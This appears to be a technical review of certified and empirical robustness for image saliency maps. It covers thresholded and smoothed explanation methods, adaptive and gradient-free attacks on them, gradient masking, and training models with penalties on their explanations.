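At the input, the plain gradient scored highest among the backward methods on certified localisation with ResNet-18, but that score is based on the very few pixels it could certify. LRP, RISE and Occlusion localised almost perfectly at K = 10%.

Anani and colleagues also deleted the pixels certified as important and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. At the input, deleting the pixels chosen by LRP and RISE caused the steepest drop. At the final layer, deleting the grid patterns produced by the plain gradient also caused a steep drop, probably because removing a regular grid of pixels damages any picture. These gradient maps would therefore have seemed faithful if judged by a deletion test alone.

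A larger radius requires either more noise or a stricter vote. When Anani and colleagues raised the noise to increase R from 0.10 to 0.22, most methods certified fewer pixels. The activation-based methods did worse on ViT-B/16 than on the convolutional networks, while RISE still performed well. The researchers didn't test LRP on the transformer because they had no direct way to extend it to that architecture.

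### Guarantees without a threshold

A certificate can also come from the network itself, which leaves the magnitudes of the scores intact. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, use the distance from the image to the nearest border of its linear region. Let z be the input to a ReLU unit before the unit cuts off negative values. Within the region, z changes linearly with the image, so the unit can't switch on or off until the image has moved by |z|/‖∇z‖₂. The smallest of these distances over all hidden units is the certified radius:

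radius = min over units of |z| / ‖∇z‖₂

For a unit with z = 0.5 and a gradient of length 10, the distance is 0.05. One unit with z close to zero is enough to make the radius tiny, and a large network has many units.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the median radius for an ordinarily trained four-layer network was 0.0006. Changing one pixel by one brightness level is a change of 0.0039, if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues also trained a network to enlarge its linear regions, which changes the model itself and not only its saliency maps. Its median radius was 0.0092 at the same accuracy of 98%, and a network with one percentage point less accuracy reached 0.0297. For an 18-layer network on photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, the exact radius required too much computation, so they searched the neighbourhood for the largest change in the gradient instead. Their training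 reduced the median of this change by only about 6%.

*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) presents CORGI, which certifies the top K positions of a class activation map without using noise or thresholds. The map is a weighted sum of the filter outputs in a network's last convolutional layer. CORGI computes upper and lower limits layer by layer, which gives a highest and lowest possible value for each position in the map over all perturbations up to a given L∞ size. If the lowest possible value of every top-K position exceeds the highest possible value of every other position, the top K can't change. A binary search finds the largest size for which this holds.

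Gu and colleagues tested CORGI on 48-by-48-pixel traffic signs, using a network with four convolutional layers. For one no-entry sign, CORGI certified all 15 top positions against changes of up to 0.0009, and an attack displaced one of them at 0.002. Over 200 signs, excluding nine with very large ratios, the smallest successful attack was typically 4.7 to 5 times the certified size. The true limit for each sign lies between the two sizes. But 0.0009 is less than a quarter of one brightness level, so any altered sign saved as an ordinary image file would be outside the certified range. CORGI takes about a minute per image and only works well on small networks. It also doesn't certify the predicted class, which needs a separate bound.

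Wang and Kong keep the averaging but drop the threshold. They average the maps over noise drawn evenly from a ball around the image, and seek a lower bound on the cosine similarity of the original and attacked maps, which is 1 when two maps point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Two nearby images have overlapping balls, and only the parts that don't overlap can make their maps differ. To limit what those parts contribute, the proof needs the largest size M that a map could have before averaging. M is known in advance for a thresholded map but can be enormous for a raw gradient map, and Wang and Kong concede that their bound then becomes trivial.

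On ImageNet their bounds for integrated gradients were only 0.17 to 0.30, equivalent to maps turned by 73 to 80 degrees. Even these are too optimistic. The formula is

T = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + a²)

where h is the original map and a is the furthest it can move. T is the cosine when the map moves at right angles to its original direction, but a move that also points backwards turns the map further. A bound of 0.30 corresponds to an a of more than three times the length of h. A map that can move that far can end up pointing the opposite way, with a cosine of −1. Wang and Kong attacked 200,000 perturbed digits for each setting and never saw a violation of the bound, but that is evidence about those attacks and doesn't repair the proof.

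### Certificates for other kinds of explanation

Work from 2026 has mostly carried certification over to other questions. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, apply the same three-way vote to circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour. Researchers find a circuit by running the network on a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and a few different examples can produce a different circuit. Anani and colleagues delete examples at random, search for the circuit again each time, and keep only the components on which the votes agree. The guarantee covers up to r added, removed or replaced examples:

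r = ⌊ log(1.5 − vote threshold) / log(deletion probability) ⌋

With a vote threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.9, r is 5. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer components and were up to 56% more accurate than uncertified ones. Leaving out unstable components therefore improved these explanations, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes to an image's pixels.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) limits changes to the input and certifies an attention head, the part of a transformer that sets how much each word or image patch draws on the others. Like CORGI, it calculates upper and lower bounds for every attention weight and certifies the set of k tokens with the highest weights.

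*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) covers prediction attacks, in which an attacker changes a limited number of input features to flip the label. For classifiers that vote over random subsets of the features, it proves a lower bound on how many of the altered features appear among the most important ones in the explanation. Nielsen and colleagues want a similar property from a saliency map after a prediction attack.

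*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) proves a guarantee about the classifier's output. For a handwritten 7, the method selects the pixels that matter most for confusing it with a 2, and a solver then checks whether any change to those pixels, up to a set size, could cause that error. The guarantee does not cover the selection itself, so the method could select different pixels for a slightly different image.

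## Was the defence tested against an attacker who knows how it works?

A certificate gives a lower limit on how much of a saliency map survives the worst perturbation. An attack gives an upper limit, because the worst perturbation does at least as much damage as any the attacker has found. Masked gradients weaken gradient attacks, which leaves that upper limit too high. The useful tests are therefore adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows every step of the defence and designs the attack around it.

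Dombrowski and colleagues had already tested the averaging step this way by aiming their attack directly at SmoothGrad maps, which were harder to manipulate than plain ones. Their attacker had a usable gradient, since an average of smooth maps is itself smooth. The threshold removes much of that gradient, which makes the rest of the defence harder to test.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Levine and colleagues adapted the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues to L2 perturbations of size ρ:

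1. Start at a random point at distance ρ from the image. If the network gives it a different label, draw another, up to 100 draws in total.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective, which is minus the sum of the scores that the original top K pixels have in the new map.
3. Move along that gradient. The first step has length ρ, and later steps shrink roughly in proportion to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If a step would change the label, halve it until the label stays the same.
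4. Pull the image back to distance ρ if it has gone too far, and clip any pixel value outside the valid range.
5. After 20 steps, begin again from a new random point. After five rounds, return the image with the highest objective.

This is a reasonable attack. Random restarts make a bad starting point matter less, and halving the step size lets the search run right up to the border with another class. Because the step size starts at ρ divided by the gradient's length, a tiny gradient doesn't slow the attack down. The hard rule produces gradients of exactly zero, which would cause a division by zero, so Levine and colleagues attacked the relaxed map, with γ = 0.01 and τ = 0.1.

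The attack was run on a ResNet-18 classifier with 144 CIFAR-10 images. K was 768, a quarter of the 3,072 scores, so two unrelated maps would overlap by about 25%. The relaxed map was clearly more stable than SmoothGrad but only about as stable as Quadratic SmoothGrad, which averages the squared derivatives and has no threshold.

### How strong was the attack?

Levine and colleagues gave the attacker a separately trained network with softplus units in place of ReLUs, rather than the ResNet-18 that produced the maps. (Their appendix calls the units "SoftMax", presumably by mistake.) Ghorbani and colleagues had kept the trained weights and replaced only the units, which gives a much closer copy. Separately trained networks can have the same accuracy but quite different gradients, so a perturbation that ruins one network's map may do less damage to the other's. An attacker who knows the defended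 network would not need to use a separately trained one.

The attacker also averaged over fewer noisy copies, using 512 when the defence used 8,192. Over 100 gradient steps, this reduced the total from 819,200 copies per image to 51,200, but gave the gradient about four times as much random scatter. The scatter is probably not the attack's main weakness, because more copies would only have given a more precise estimate of a slope that leaves out the jump at the lower cutoff.

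The choice of K makes this worse. Each noisy copy gives a score above zero to only 308 elements, while the overlap counts the top 768. Since the scores add up to at most 308, the element in 768th place can score no more than 308/768, or 0.40. Elements near that place score zero in most noisy copies, so their final score depends heavily on how often they cross the lower cutoff. The attack's gradient was least informative about these elements, which also affect the overlap most because they are the easiest to push out of the top quarter.

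The same mismatch can also make the defence look less robust than it is. Elements that pass the cutoff in only some of the copies can swap ranks when the noise changes, even without an attack. Interpreting the overlap fairly requires a control in which the defender maps the unaltered image twice, with fresh noise each time.

Levine and colleagues left images out of the averages when the attack "failed", meaning that none of the random starting points kept the original label. Counting those images as fully stable would have overstated the defence's robustness. Dropping them can still bias the result, because the images left at large ρ are those whose labels withstand random noise, and their maps may be more stable too. On handwritten digits the failure rate was at most 0.11%, but the paper gives no rate for CIFAR-10. Starting the search from the original image, which always has the right label,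 would have avoided the problem.

A sample of 144 images is enough for this comparison. If the overlap varies by 10 percentage points from image to image, the average is accurate to within about 1.6 points.

It is also unclear whether the attack worked better than chance. Levine and colleagues compared it with random perturbations and with an L2 version of Ghorbani's attack on plain gradient maps and on SmoothGrad with 64 copies, but they describe no such comparison for the thresholded map, where the gradient is least reliable. They also don't describe testing the altered images on the hard version, which would have taken little extra work because the attacker already has the images and only needs to compute one more map for each.

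### The tie with Quadratic SmoothGrad

Quadratic SmoothGrad held up as well on CIFAR-10 as the relaxed map with the same number of noisy copies when both faced the same attack, although the relaxed map has the stronger proof. Quadratic SmoothGrad had practically no certificate on ImageNet.

One explanation is that the certificate understates the robustness of Quadratic SmoothGrad. Outliers cause its scores to bunch up near zero, which ruins the certificate but doesn't make the ranking easier to attack. In that case thresholding adds a proof but no measurable resistance. The other explanation is that the attack was weaker against the relaxed map. Squaring is smooth, so with softplus units the attacker gets the complete gradient of a Quadratic SmoothGrad map, but only part of the gradient of a thresholded one. An equally good attack on both would then turn the tie into a loss for the relaxed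 map. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and neither supports the idea that thresholding protects a map better than squaring does.

Even the improvement over SmoothGrad may have little to do with the threshold. As Levine and colleagues define the methods, SmoothGrad averages the signed derivatives and then takes the absolute value, while the relaxed and quadratic versions remove the sign in every noisy copy. Suppose a pixel's derivative is +0.6 in half the copies and −0.5 in the other half. The signed average is 0.05 and the average size is 0.55. If a perturbation shifts the balance to 55:45, the signed average doubles to 0.105, while the average size rises only to 0.555. This cancellation alone could make SmoothGrad fragile. A comparison with Scaled SmoothGrad, which removes the signs but doesn't threshold, would settle this.

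### A transferred attack

Liu and colleagues attacked only the plain gradient map, not the defended maps. They ran 300 steps of Ghorbani's attack against the top 2,500 elements of the plain map, changing each pixel value by at most 8/256, and then measured how much the same altered images changed the maps of Sparsified SmoothGrad and of their own method. This is a transfer test, as they say, and it shows what happens when the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

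The attack may also be weaker than the original. When a perturbation exceeds the limit, Ghorbani and colleagues reduce only the pixel changes that are too large. The procedure printed by Liu and colleagues shrinks the whole perturbation until its largest entry fits. If one pixel value has changed by 0.06 and the others by 0.01, a limit of 0.03 leaves the smaller changes at 0.01 under the original rule but halves them to 0.005 under the printed one.

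Their numbers also mix the effect of the attack with sampling noise. Doubling the attack size from 0.02 to 0.04 reduced their own method's overlap by less than five more points, so the attack probably didn't cause most of the one-third loss already seen at 0.02. With only 50 noisy copies, two maps of the same unaltered photograph would differ in many of their top elements. The comparison between the two defences is still useful because both were tested on the same altered images, but it measures stability under noise at least as much as resistance to attack.

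### An attacker who knows about the median

*Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) goes further with a related defence called MeTFA, which also computes maps for many noisy copies of the image. For each pixel, MeTFA then works out a confidence interval for the median score and averages only the scores inside that interval. Clipping instead caps the highest pixels within each copy's map.

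The test covered attacks on three kinds of map for 100 ImageNet images. The attacker chooses a target map and uses an objective similar to that of Dombrowski and colleagues. The adaptive version adds a term that also pulls the MeTFA map towards the target, and the attacker uses the same settings as the defender. The table shows the average distance per pixel between the target and the map the user would see. A larger distance is better for the defender.

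| Map | No defence | MeTFA, attacker unaware | MeTFA, attacker aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAM | 0.093 | 0.279 | 0.171 |
| LRP | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| MASK | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.165 |

For class activation maps (CAM), knowing about the defence let the attacker recover 58% of the effectiveness it had lost. For LRP and for MASK, which searches for a small important region by optimisation, the attacker recovered only 7% and 9%. Gan and colleagues conclude that MeTFA weakens even an informed attacker, which is fair for this attack. But the attack did best on CAM, whose maps need only first derivatives, and masked gradients would produce the same pattern. The attacker's objective also keeps a term for the undefended map, which the user never sees, and this weakens the attack slightly. Without the distance between the target and the map of the unaltered image, we can't tell whether 0.064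 means that the attack fell slightly short or failed completely.

Gan and colleagues left out methods such as LIME and RISE, which explain a prediction by hiding random parts of the image. They write that existing attacks could not be used on these methods because no gradient information is available. Even if existing attacks don't work on them, the maps aren't necessarily safe. For RISE, the claim is also wrong if the attacker has the model, because every class score that goes into a RISE map has an ordinary gradient. An attack would need thousands of backward passes per step, which is a lot of computation but possible.

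### Attacks that need no gradient

Attackers can work around missing gradients. Tamam and colleagues describe their attack as the first black-box attack on gradient-based explanations of image classifiers, and credit Kuppa and Le-Khac with an earlier one for tabular data in 2020. *SAFARI* (2022) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best of a population of altered images. It searches for the largest change in the explanation that leaves the predicted class the same, and for the smallest change in the explanation when the class flips. According to the survey *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023), *SAFARI* also estimates how likely a misleading explanation is within the allowed range of image changes, in addition to finding the worst cases.

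A genetic algorithm has an advantage over gradient attacks against thresholded maps because it can minimise the top-K overlap directly. Gradient attacks have to replace the overlap with a smooth substitute, because it changes in jumps.

The one-step attack by Pesce and colleagues could run against Sparsified SmoothGrad unchanged. If it damaged a sparsified map, that would prove the map can be attacked. But the attack doesn't search for an effective perturbation, so its failure would be very weak evidence that the defence is robust.

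Avoiding backpropagation isn't enough to avoid masking. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked classifiers that detect phishing websites and network intrusions. One of them was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Its output is constant over small regions of the input and jumps between them, much like a hard-thresholded map. They measured robustness as the average accuracy over a range of attack sizes:

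- ZOO, which estimates the gradient by nudging one feature at a time, left XGBoost with 0.980 on the phishing data, against an accuracy of 0.981 with no attack.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, brought it down to 0.362.

ZOO's tiny input changes almost never crossed a border between regions, so its gradient estimates were close to zero and it moved more or less at random. Running it for 200 steps instead of 20 made no difference. On the 48 phishing features, its default settings used 980 queries per attack size, while Square Attack used 150. These attacks targeted predictions, but an attacker who tried to estimate a hard map's slope from tiny changes would have the same problem. The map usually wouldn't change if the noise were held fixed, and if each query used fresh noise, the difference between two maps would be almost entirely sampling error. The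 attacker has to use either changes about as large as the defence's own noise, as the estimate based on Stein's identity does, or a random search.

### Signs of masking

Boenisch and colleagues collected seven properties that a model with healthy gradients should have, most of which also apply to saliency maps. The table adds two controls that maps need because the defence is random, and compares each check with what Levine and colleagues describe for the thresholded map.

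| Check | Result if the gradients are usable | Levine and colleagues, relaxed map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise of the same size | Does less damage than the attack | Only for plain and SmoothGrad maps |
| Fresh noise, unaltered image | Overlap stays well above the attacked overlap | Not described |
| More steps | Damage grows, then levels off | One setting |
| Larger perturbations | Overlap keeps falling | Several sizes |
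| No size limit | Overlap falls to that of two unrelated photographs of the class | Not described |
| Gradient-free attack | Does less damage than the gradient attack | Not described |
| Attack on a similar substitute network | Does less damage than a direct attack | Only the substitute attack |

None of these checks is decisive alone. Overlap can level off with more steps either because the attack has found the worst case or because it is stuck, and only a different kind of attack can distinguish the two. Boenisch and colleagues followed their stalled gradient attack with one that uses only the predicted label.

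### How a classifier defence fell

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a recent defence against prediction attacks, shows how these checks work together. It feeds a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes predictions from many of the network's layers, and combines them with an operation called CrossMax. CrossMax normalises the predictions, sorts them, and returns the third-highest value for each class. Sparsified SmoothGrad also adds noise and then selects values by rank.

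The defence looked convincing because it kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks. Its gradients also looked meaningful to people. When an attacker pushed a blank image towards the class "cat", cat-like features appeared.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first plotted the loss, which the attack tries to raise, over a two-dimensional slice of the space around an image. The surface was covered in spikes, where gradient ascent gets stuck. Fixing the random numbers made the surface much smoother, and averaging over many draws smoothed it partly, which suggested that the noise was one cause of the spikes.

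They then tested the attack itself. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have a misclassified neighbour within the attack's perturbation limit, then ran the original evaluation's attack on it. The attack found that neighbour only 60% of the time. Since it missed 40% of the misclassified neighbours known to exist, its failure to find one in the original network doesn't show that none exists.

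Existing techniques were enough to repair the attack. Running 500 small steps against the full defence lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 54.0%. Images made by attacking a version that replaced CrossMax with a simple average lowered it to 32.6% when used against the real defence. Averaging the gradient over the noise lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.8%. Averaging over more than about 100 noise draws per step brought no consistent improvement, which is another reason not to worry much about the 512 copies in the CIFAR-10 experiment on maps.

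The biggest single gain came from attacking a copy of the defence without its rank-based step. The equivalent for saliency maps is to attack a copy that keeps the noise and averaging but has no threshold, then test the altered images on the thresholded map. Liu and colleagues also removed the averaging, so their substitute resembled the defended map much less.

The first version of the report by Zhang and colleagues overstated the attack's effect because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate script checks them against the original defence.

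### What a convincing test would involve

An adaptive test of a sparsified map should target the hard version, because it has the strongest certificate. The attacker gets the trained weights and replaces the ReLUs in that network with softplus units. The attacker also replaces the threshold with an S-shaped curve, on the backward pass only, and makes the curve wide enough that a good share of the noisy copies fall on its slope. The attack averages over fresh noise at every step, and the attacker increases the number of copies until the damage stops growing.

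A gradient-free attack and an attack transferred from the version without a threshold then run on the same images with the same limits. The result for each image is the lowest overlap that any attack achieves. K should match τ, so that the overlap doesn't depend on elements that barely make it into the map.

The attack also needs to be tested on a saliency method with a planted weakness, such as the made-up one from the counterexample to the L∞ guarantee, which switches from highlighting the left half of an image to the right half at an average brightness of 0.5. For a CIFAR-10 image with an average of 0.499 and noise with σ = 0.1, the method highlights the left half in 71% of the noisy copies. Raising every value by 0.002, a perturbation with an L2 size of only 0.11, makes it highlight the right half in 71% of them, and the overlap for K = n/2 drops from 100% to zero. Backpropagation through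 this method gives a gradient of zero everywhere. If an attack can't find this change, its failure to change a real map is not good evidence that the map is stable.

The attacked overlap belongs on the same plot as the certificate, for the same K, noise, number of copies and perturbation sizes. The worst-case overlap lies between the two curves, so the gap between them is the remaining uncertainty about it.

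The test is practical for small images. The earlier estimate for a CIFAR-10 image was 4,800 copies per step, so 300 gradient-free steps on each of 144 images take about 207 million forward and backward passes. A ResNet-18 on one modern graphics card could plausibly run 10,000 passes a second, which would take about six hours for each perturbation size. ImageNet images would need roughly 50 times as many passes for the same precision, and each pass would be slower, so a test there would have to rely on rougher estimates.

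No published study appears to have tested a sparsified map against an attacker who knows how the defence works. Levine and colleagues came closest. They used softplus units, averaged over noise and, in an appendix, plotted the overlap under attack beside the certificate for small perturbations. However, they did not use an approximate derivative for the jump or try a gradient-free attack. Anani and colleagues evaluated their thresholded maps with measures that don't involve an attacker. Existing black-box attacks on explanations could be used for this test, but so far they have been tried on undefended maps.

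## What is lost when an explanation is no longer differentiable?

Like attackers, some developers need a saliency map's derivative. They use it to train a model so that its maps look right or stay stable, or to measure how easily a map changes. A hard threshold blocks both uses unless the developer finds a substitute for the missing derivative, which an attacker can also use.

### Training on explanations

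Training normally adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction errors, and an attribution prior adds a term to the training loss that also penalises bad saliency maps. According to *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), any function of any attribution method can serve as the penalty, and the first version penalised gradients on input features that a person had marked as undesirable. A developer could use such a penalty to stop an X-ray classifier from relying on the hospital's label in the corner of the scan.

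Researchers still train models this way. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called EGAT. At each step, it alters the training images to raise the classification error, then penalises any resulting change in the model's output and in its Grad-CAM map. A further term pulls the map towards a greyscale copy of the image, an easily computed guide to where the objects are. On LabelMe, one of the test photograph collections, EGAT kept 55.7% accuracy under a ten-step prediction attack, compared with 4.2% for ordinary training. It added 16% to the training time.

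Those results don't show how much the penalty on map changes contributed. Removing the greyscale term didn't change accuracy under attack on LabelMe, but that version still included the penalty. However much it contributed, the penalty can only work if the map has a derivative with respect to the weights.

The derivative of a saliency map with respect to the image can be used to check how stable the map is. If H_i is the gradient of pixel i's saliency score, a small perturbation of L2 size ε changes that score by at most about ε·‖H_i‖, and changes the gap between the scores of pixels i and j by at most about ε·‖H_i − H_j‖. In the earlier table of ten pixels, the raw scores of pixels 5 and 6 differ by 0.02, so if ‖H_5 − H_6‖ were 1, a perturbation of size about 0.02 could make them swap places. For a hard-thresholded map every H is zero, so the same calculation would wrongly imply that no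 perturbation can change the map.

### A penalty with no slope

Levine and colleagues include a short training recipe in an appendix to the paper that introduced Sparsified SmoothGrad. For each image x with label y, they search for a perturbed image x̃ whose map differs as much as possible, and then train the network on

loss = classification loss(x, y) + λ · ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖²

Here g is the plain gradient map, and λ sets the weight given to a stable map relative to a correct prediction. According to the paper, the method could work for any map that is differentiable with respect to the input, which excludes the paper's own hard-thresholded map.

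Training reduces a loss by following its slope with respect to the weights θ. If the thresholded map h replaces g, the chain rule gives the slope of the second term as

(∂penalty/∂h) · (∂h/∂g) · (∂g/∂θ)

The middle factor is zero, as it is for an attacker.

Suppose pixels 5 and 6 have raw scores of 0.12 and 0.10 in the original image, and the perturbation swaps them. The penalty on the raw map is 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008, and its slope with respect to pixel 6's score in the perturbed image is 0.04, so training pushes that score down. The penalty on the thresholded map is 1² + 1² = 2, which is 2,500 times larger, but its slope is zero. Training therefore produces the same network as it would with λ = 0. Because the total loss still includes the penalty, a developer who watches only the total might not notice that the penalty has no effect.

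ReLU units don't cause this problem. In a network with a single unit, S = w · max(0, v·x), the gradient is w·v whenever the unit is on. A small change to x doesn't change that product, which hinders an attacker, but a change to w or v does, so a penalty on a ReLU network's raw map can still train the weights. Levine and colleagues still used softplus units in their training experiment, because the search for x̃ needs the map's derivative with respect to the image.

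Averaging over noisy copies of the image doesn't restore the training signal. Stein's identity works for an attacker because the defence adds noise to the image, which the attacker changes, whereas the developer changes the weights, which have no noise added. Adding noise to the weights would work in principle, but the number of samples needed grows with the number of values perturbed, and a ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights. A hard threshold therefore hinders the developer more than the attacker.

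### Keeping some of the scores differentiable

Levine and colleagues proposed the relaxed variant partly because certain applications may need at least some of the map to be differentiable. Only the scores between the two cutoffs have a derivative of their own, so a penalty on this map can fail to change the scores that most need changing.

Suppose pixels 1 to 3 in the ten-pixel table lie outside the object, and the developer penalises the sum of their values in the relaxed map, 1 + 1 + 0.90. The penalty's slope with respect to pixel 3's raw score is 5, so training lowers that score, as it should. Pixel 1 has the highest raw score of the three, but its slope is zero because it is above the cap. Pixel 2 sets the clipping level and has a slope of −4.5, so training raises its score, even though it is also outside the object. This reduces the penalty by lowering pixel 3's value in the map.

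### Soft thresholds and Sparse MoreauGrad

A soft threshold subtracts a fixed amount η from the size of every score and sets any score smaller than η to zero. With η = 0.11, the raw scores of pixels 1 to 5 become 0.89, 0.09, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.01, and the other five become zero. If pixel 6's raw score rises from 0.10 to 0.13, its thresholded value rises from 0 to 0.02 and pixel 5's does not change, whereas in the relaxed map both values jump.

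Zhang and Farnia, in *MoreauGrad*, get a soft threshold from an optimisation problem. For an image x and a class score f, Sparse MoreauGrad finds the image x* that minimises

f(x̃) + (1/(2ρ)) · ‖x̃ − x‖₂² + η · ‖x̃ − x‖₁

over all images x̃. The map is (x* − x)/ρ, so it shows which pixels the method moved to lower the class score, and how far.

The sparsity comes from the last term. The squared term is almost zero for a tiny movement, but the last term adds η per unit however small the movement is. A pixel therefore moves only if moving it lowers the class score by more than η per unit. Every other pixel stays where it was and gets a score of exactly zero. For a pixel that does move, the size of its score is the size of the class score's derivative at x*, minus η.

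Unlike τ, η doesn't fix the number of pixels in the map. An image with large gradients keeps more pixels than one with small gradients, so the zeros carry some information about the model. However, the developer has to tune η by trial. Soft thresholding also exaggerates outliers. Pixel 1's score was five times pixel 2's before the subtraction and is about ten times afterwards. Pixels below η still have a slope of zero, so a training penalty can't bring them into the map. But the values no longer jump, so the average of the derivatives over noisy copies equals the derivative of the averaged map.

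Zhang and Farnia prove that the map changes smoothly if the curvature of f never falls below some value −c. For any ρ between 0 and 1/c, a perturbation δ changes the map by an L2 distance of at most

‖δ‖₂ / min(ρ, 1/c − ρ)

The bound is tightest at ρ = 1/(2c), where it equals 2c·‖δ‖₂. A ReLU network generally breaks the assumption, because its score can have downward kinks, where the curvature is infinitely negative. Zhang and Farnia therefore also offer a version that averages f over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If f can change by at most L per unit of distance, the averaged score satisfies the assumption with c = L/σ.

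The best possible bound is then 2L/σ per unit of perturbation. A short calculation shows that the SmoothGrad map, which is the gradient of the averaged score, can change by at most about 0.8·L/σ per unit. The proof therefore does not show that Sparse MoreauGrad is more stable than averaging alone. The bound also limits only the distance between two maps, so pixels with similar scores can still swap ranks.

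In their experiments, Zhang and Farnia chose ρ by a rule of thumb that gave 1 for their normalised images, so the theorem requires c to be below 1. With noise of σ = 0.2, for example, this is guaranteed only if the class score changes by less than 0.2 per unit of L2 distance.

The MoreauGrad paper compares its method with Sparsified SmoothGrad and others on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a smaller version of ImageNet, using the L2 attack of Levine and colleagues. It reports that MoreauGrad did better than the others on top-K overlap, distance between the maps, and a measure of visual similarity. But the threshold in Sparsified SmoothGrad masks the gradient, and MoreauGrad can mask it too, because the gradient has to pass through a series of optimisation steps. Either map may look more stable than it is, so the comparison doesn't establish which is harder to attack.

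### A stand-in used only in training

A developer can apply the exact threshold to the map that users see and train with an approximate derivative. The simplest choice is the derivative of the S-shaped curve that an adaptive attacker would use.

*Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020) gives a more principled method for operations that make discrete choices, such as sorting or finding a shortest path. The method adds noise to the operation's inputs and averages the results. The average is never flat, and its derivative is an expectation that sampling can estimate. Picking the pixels with the largest scores is such an operation, with the raw scores as inputs. If pixels 5 and 6 are the candidates for the last place and each score gets fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, pixel 6 takes the place in 24% of the draws. Raising its score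 by 0.001 increases that to 25%, so training has a nonzero gradient.

Each draw of noise requires only one more sort, because the noise is added after the network has computed the gradient map. Too little noise makes the estimated slope erratic, but with too much, the network learns to stabilise a blurred selection that differs from the one users see.

Another option is to train on a differentiable substitute that moves in the same direction. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduces R2ET, a training method meant to keep the top K pixels of a plain gradient map ranked above the rest in the neighbourhood of an image. Whether one pixel outranks another is a yes-or-no outcome with no slope to train on, so R2ET rewards larger gaps between the two scores and penalises the map's sensitivity to the image. This needs two backward passes per training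 image, while estimating the gap directly needs two for every point sampled around the image.

In its basic form, R2ET adds up the gaps between the score of every top-K pixel and that of every pixel outside the top K. The sum has the same slope with respect to each top-K pixel's score, so raising the score of pixel 1, which is in no danger of losing its place, increases the sum as much as raising the score of pixel 5, which could easily lose its place. A faster version compares only pairs of pixels just either side of the cutoff, where ranks are most likely to change.

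When an explanation method has no convenient derivative, the EGAT paper suggests training a second network to imitate the explanation and using that network's output in the training loss. The developer then also has to check that the imitation stays accurate as the model changes.

Even with a good approximation, training through an averaged map takes a lot of computation. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) timed the training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a penalty on expected gradients, a method that averages gradients over reference images. With 32 references, each step took 1.12 seconds, compared with 0.0086 seconds for the paper's own method, which needs no averaging. If the time grows in proportion to the number of copies, 50 noisy copies would take about 1.75 seconds per step, and the 8,192 copies used for the ImageNet certificates would take nearly five minutes.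 A developer would probably train on the plain gradient map and apply the noise and threshold only when showing a map to a user.

### Training without differentiating the threshold

Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, used thresholded maps in training without needing a derivative for the threshold:

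1. Train a first network on images altered by prediction attacks, so that it becomes robust.
2. Compute its SmoothGrad map for every training image, using 50 noisy copies.
3. Set every value within one standard deviation of the map's average to zero, and store the result.
4. Train a second network to classify the images correctly, to make its plain gradient map point in the same direction as the stored map, and to keep that gradient small.

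The thresholded map is a constant when the second network trains, like a label, so only that network's plain gradient map needs a derivative. This threshold applies once, to the finished average, unlike the one in Sparsified SmoothGrad.

On CIFAR-10, the second network classified 63.7% of images correctly under an L2 attack of size 80/255, compared with 11.8% for an ordinary network and 75.1% for a network trained directly on attacked images. Much of the gain came from keeping the gradient small. Accuracy was still 58.2% when the pixels in the robust network's targets were shuffled at random, but only 53.8% with unshuffled targets from an ordinary network. Good targets helped, but they had to come from a network that was already robust, so Noack and colleagues don't recommend the method as a practical defence. The second network's users would also see a plain gradient map, with no threshold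 to protect it.

A developer who mainly wants a sparse map can train the network to have sparse gradients. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that sparsifying a finished map lowered its fidelity to the original by more than 82%, and avoids that loss by changing the training instead. The zeros come from an L1 penalty, as in Sparse MoreauGrad. According to *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, adversarial training implicitly places this penalty on the gradients. The map stays differentiable, but the developer has to retrain the model.

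Losing the training signal matters less if penalties on saliency maps don't improve the model much. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this on pictures of clothes pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They added misleading clues, such as a coloured square that usually matched the correct answer. Penalties on the gradient map raised the share of importance that fell on the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy without the clues rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with the background removed, which needs no saliency map, raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

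The penalties on the plain gradient map also improved SmoothGrad and integrated-gradients maps in similar ways. This is some evidence that a developer can train on one gradient map and show users another, but Dembinsky and colleagues didn't test a sparsified map.

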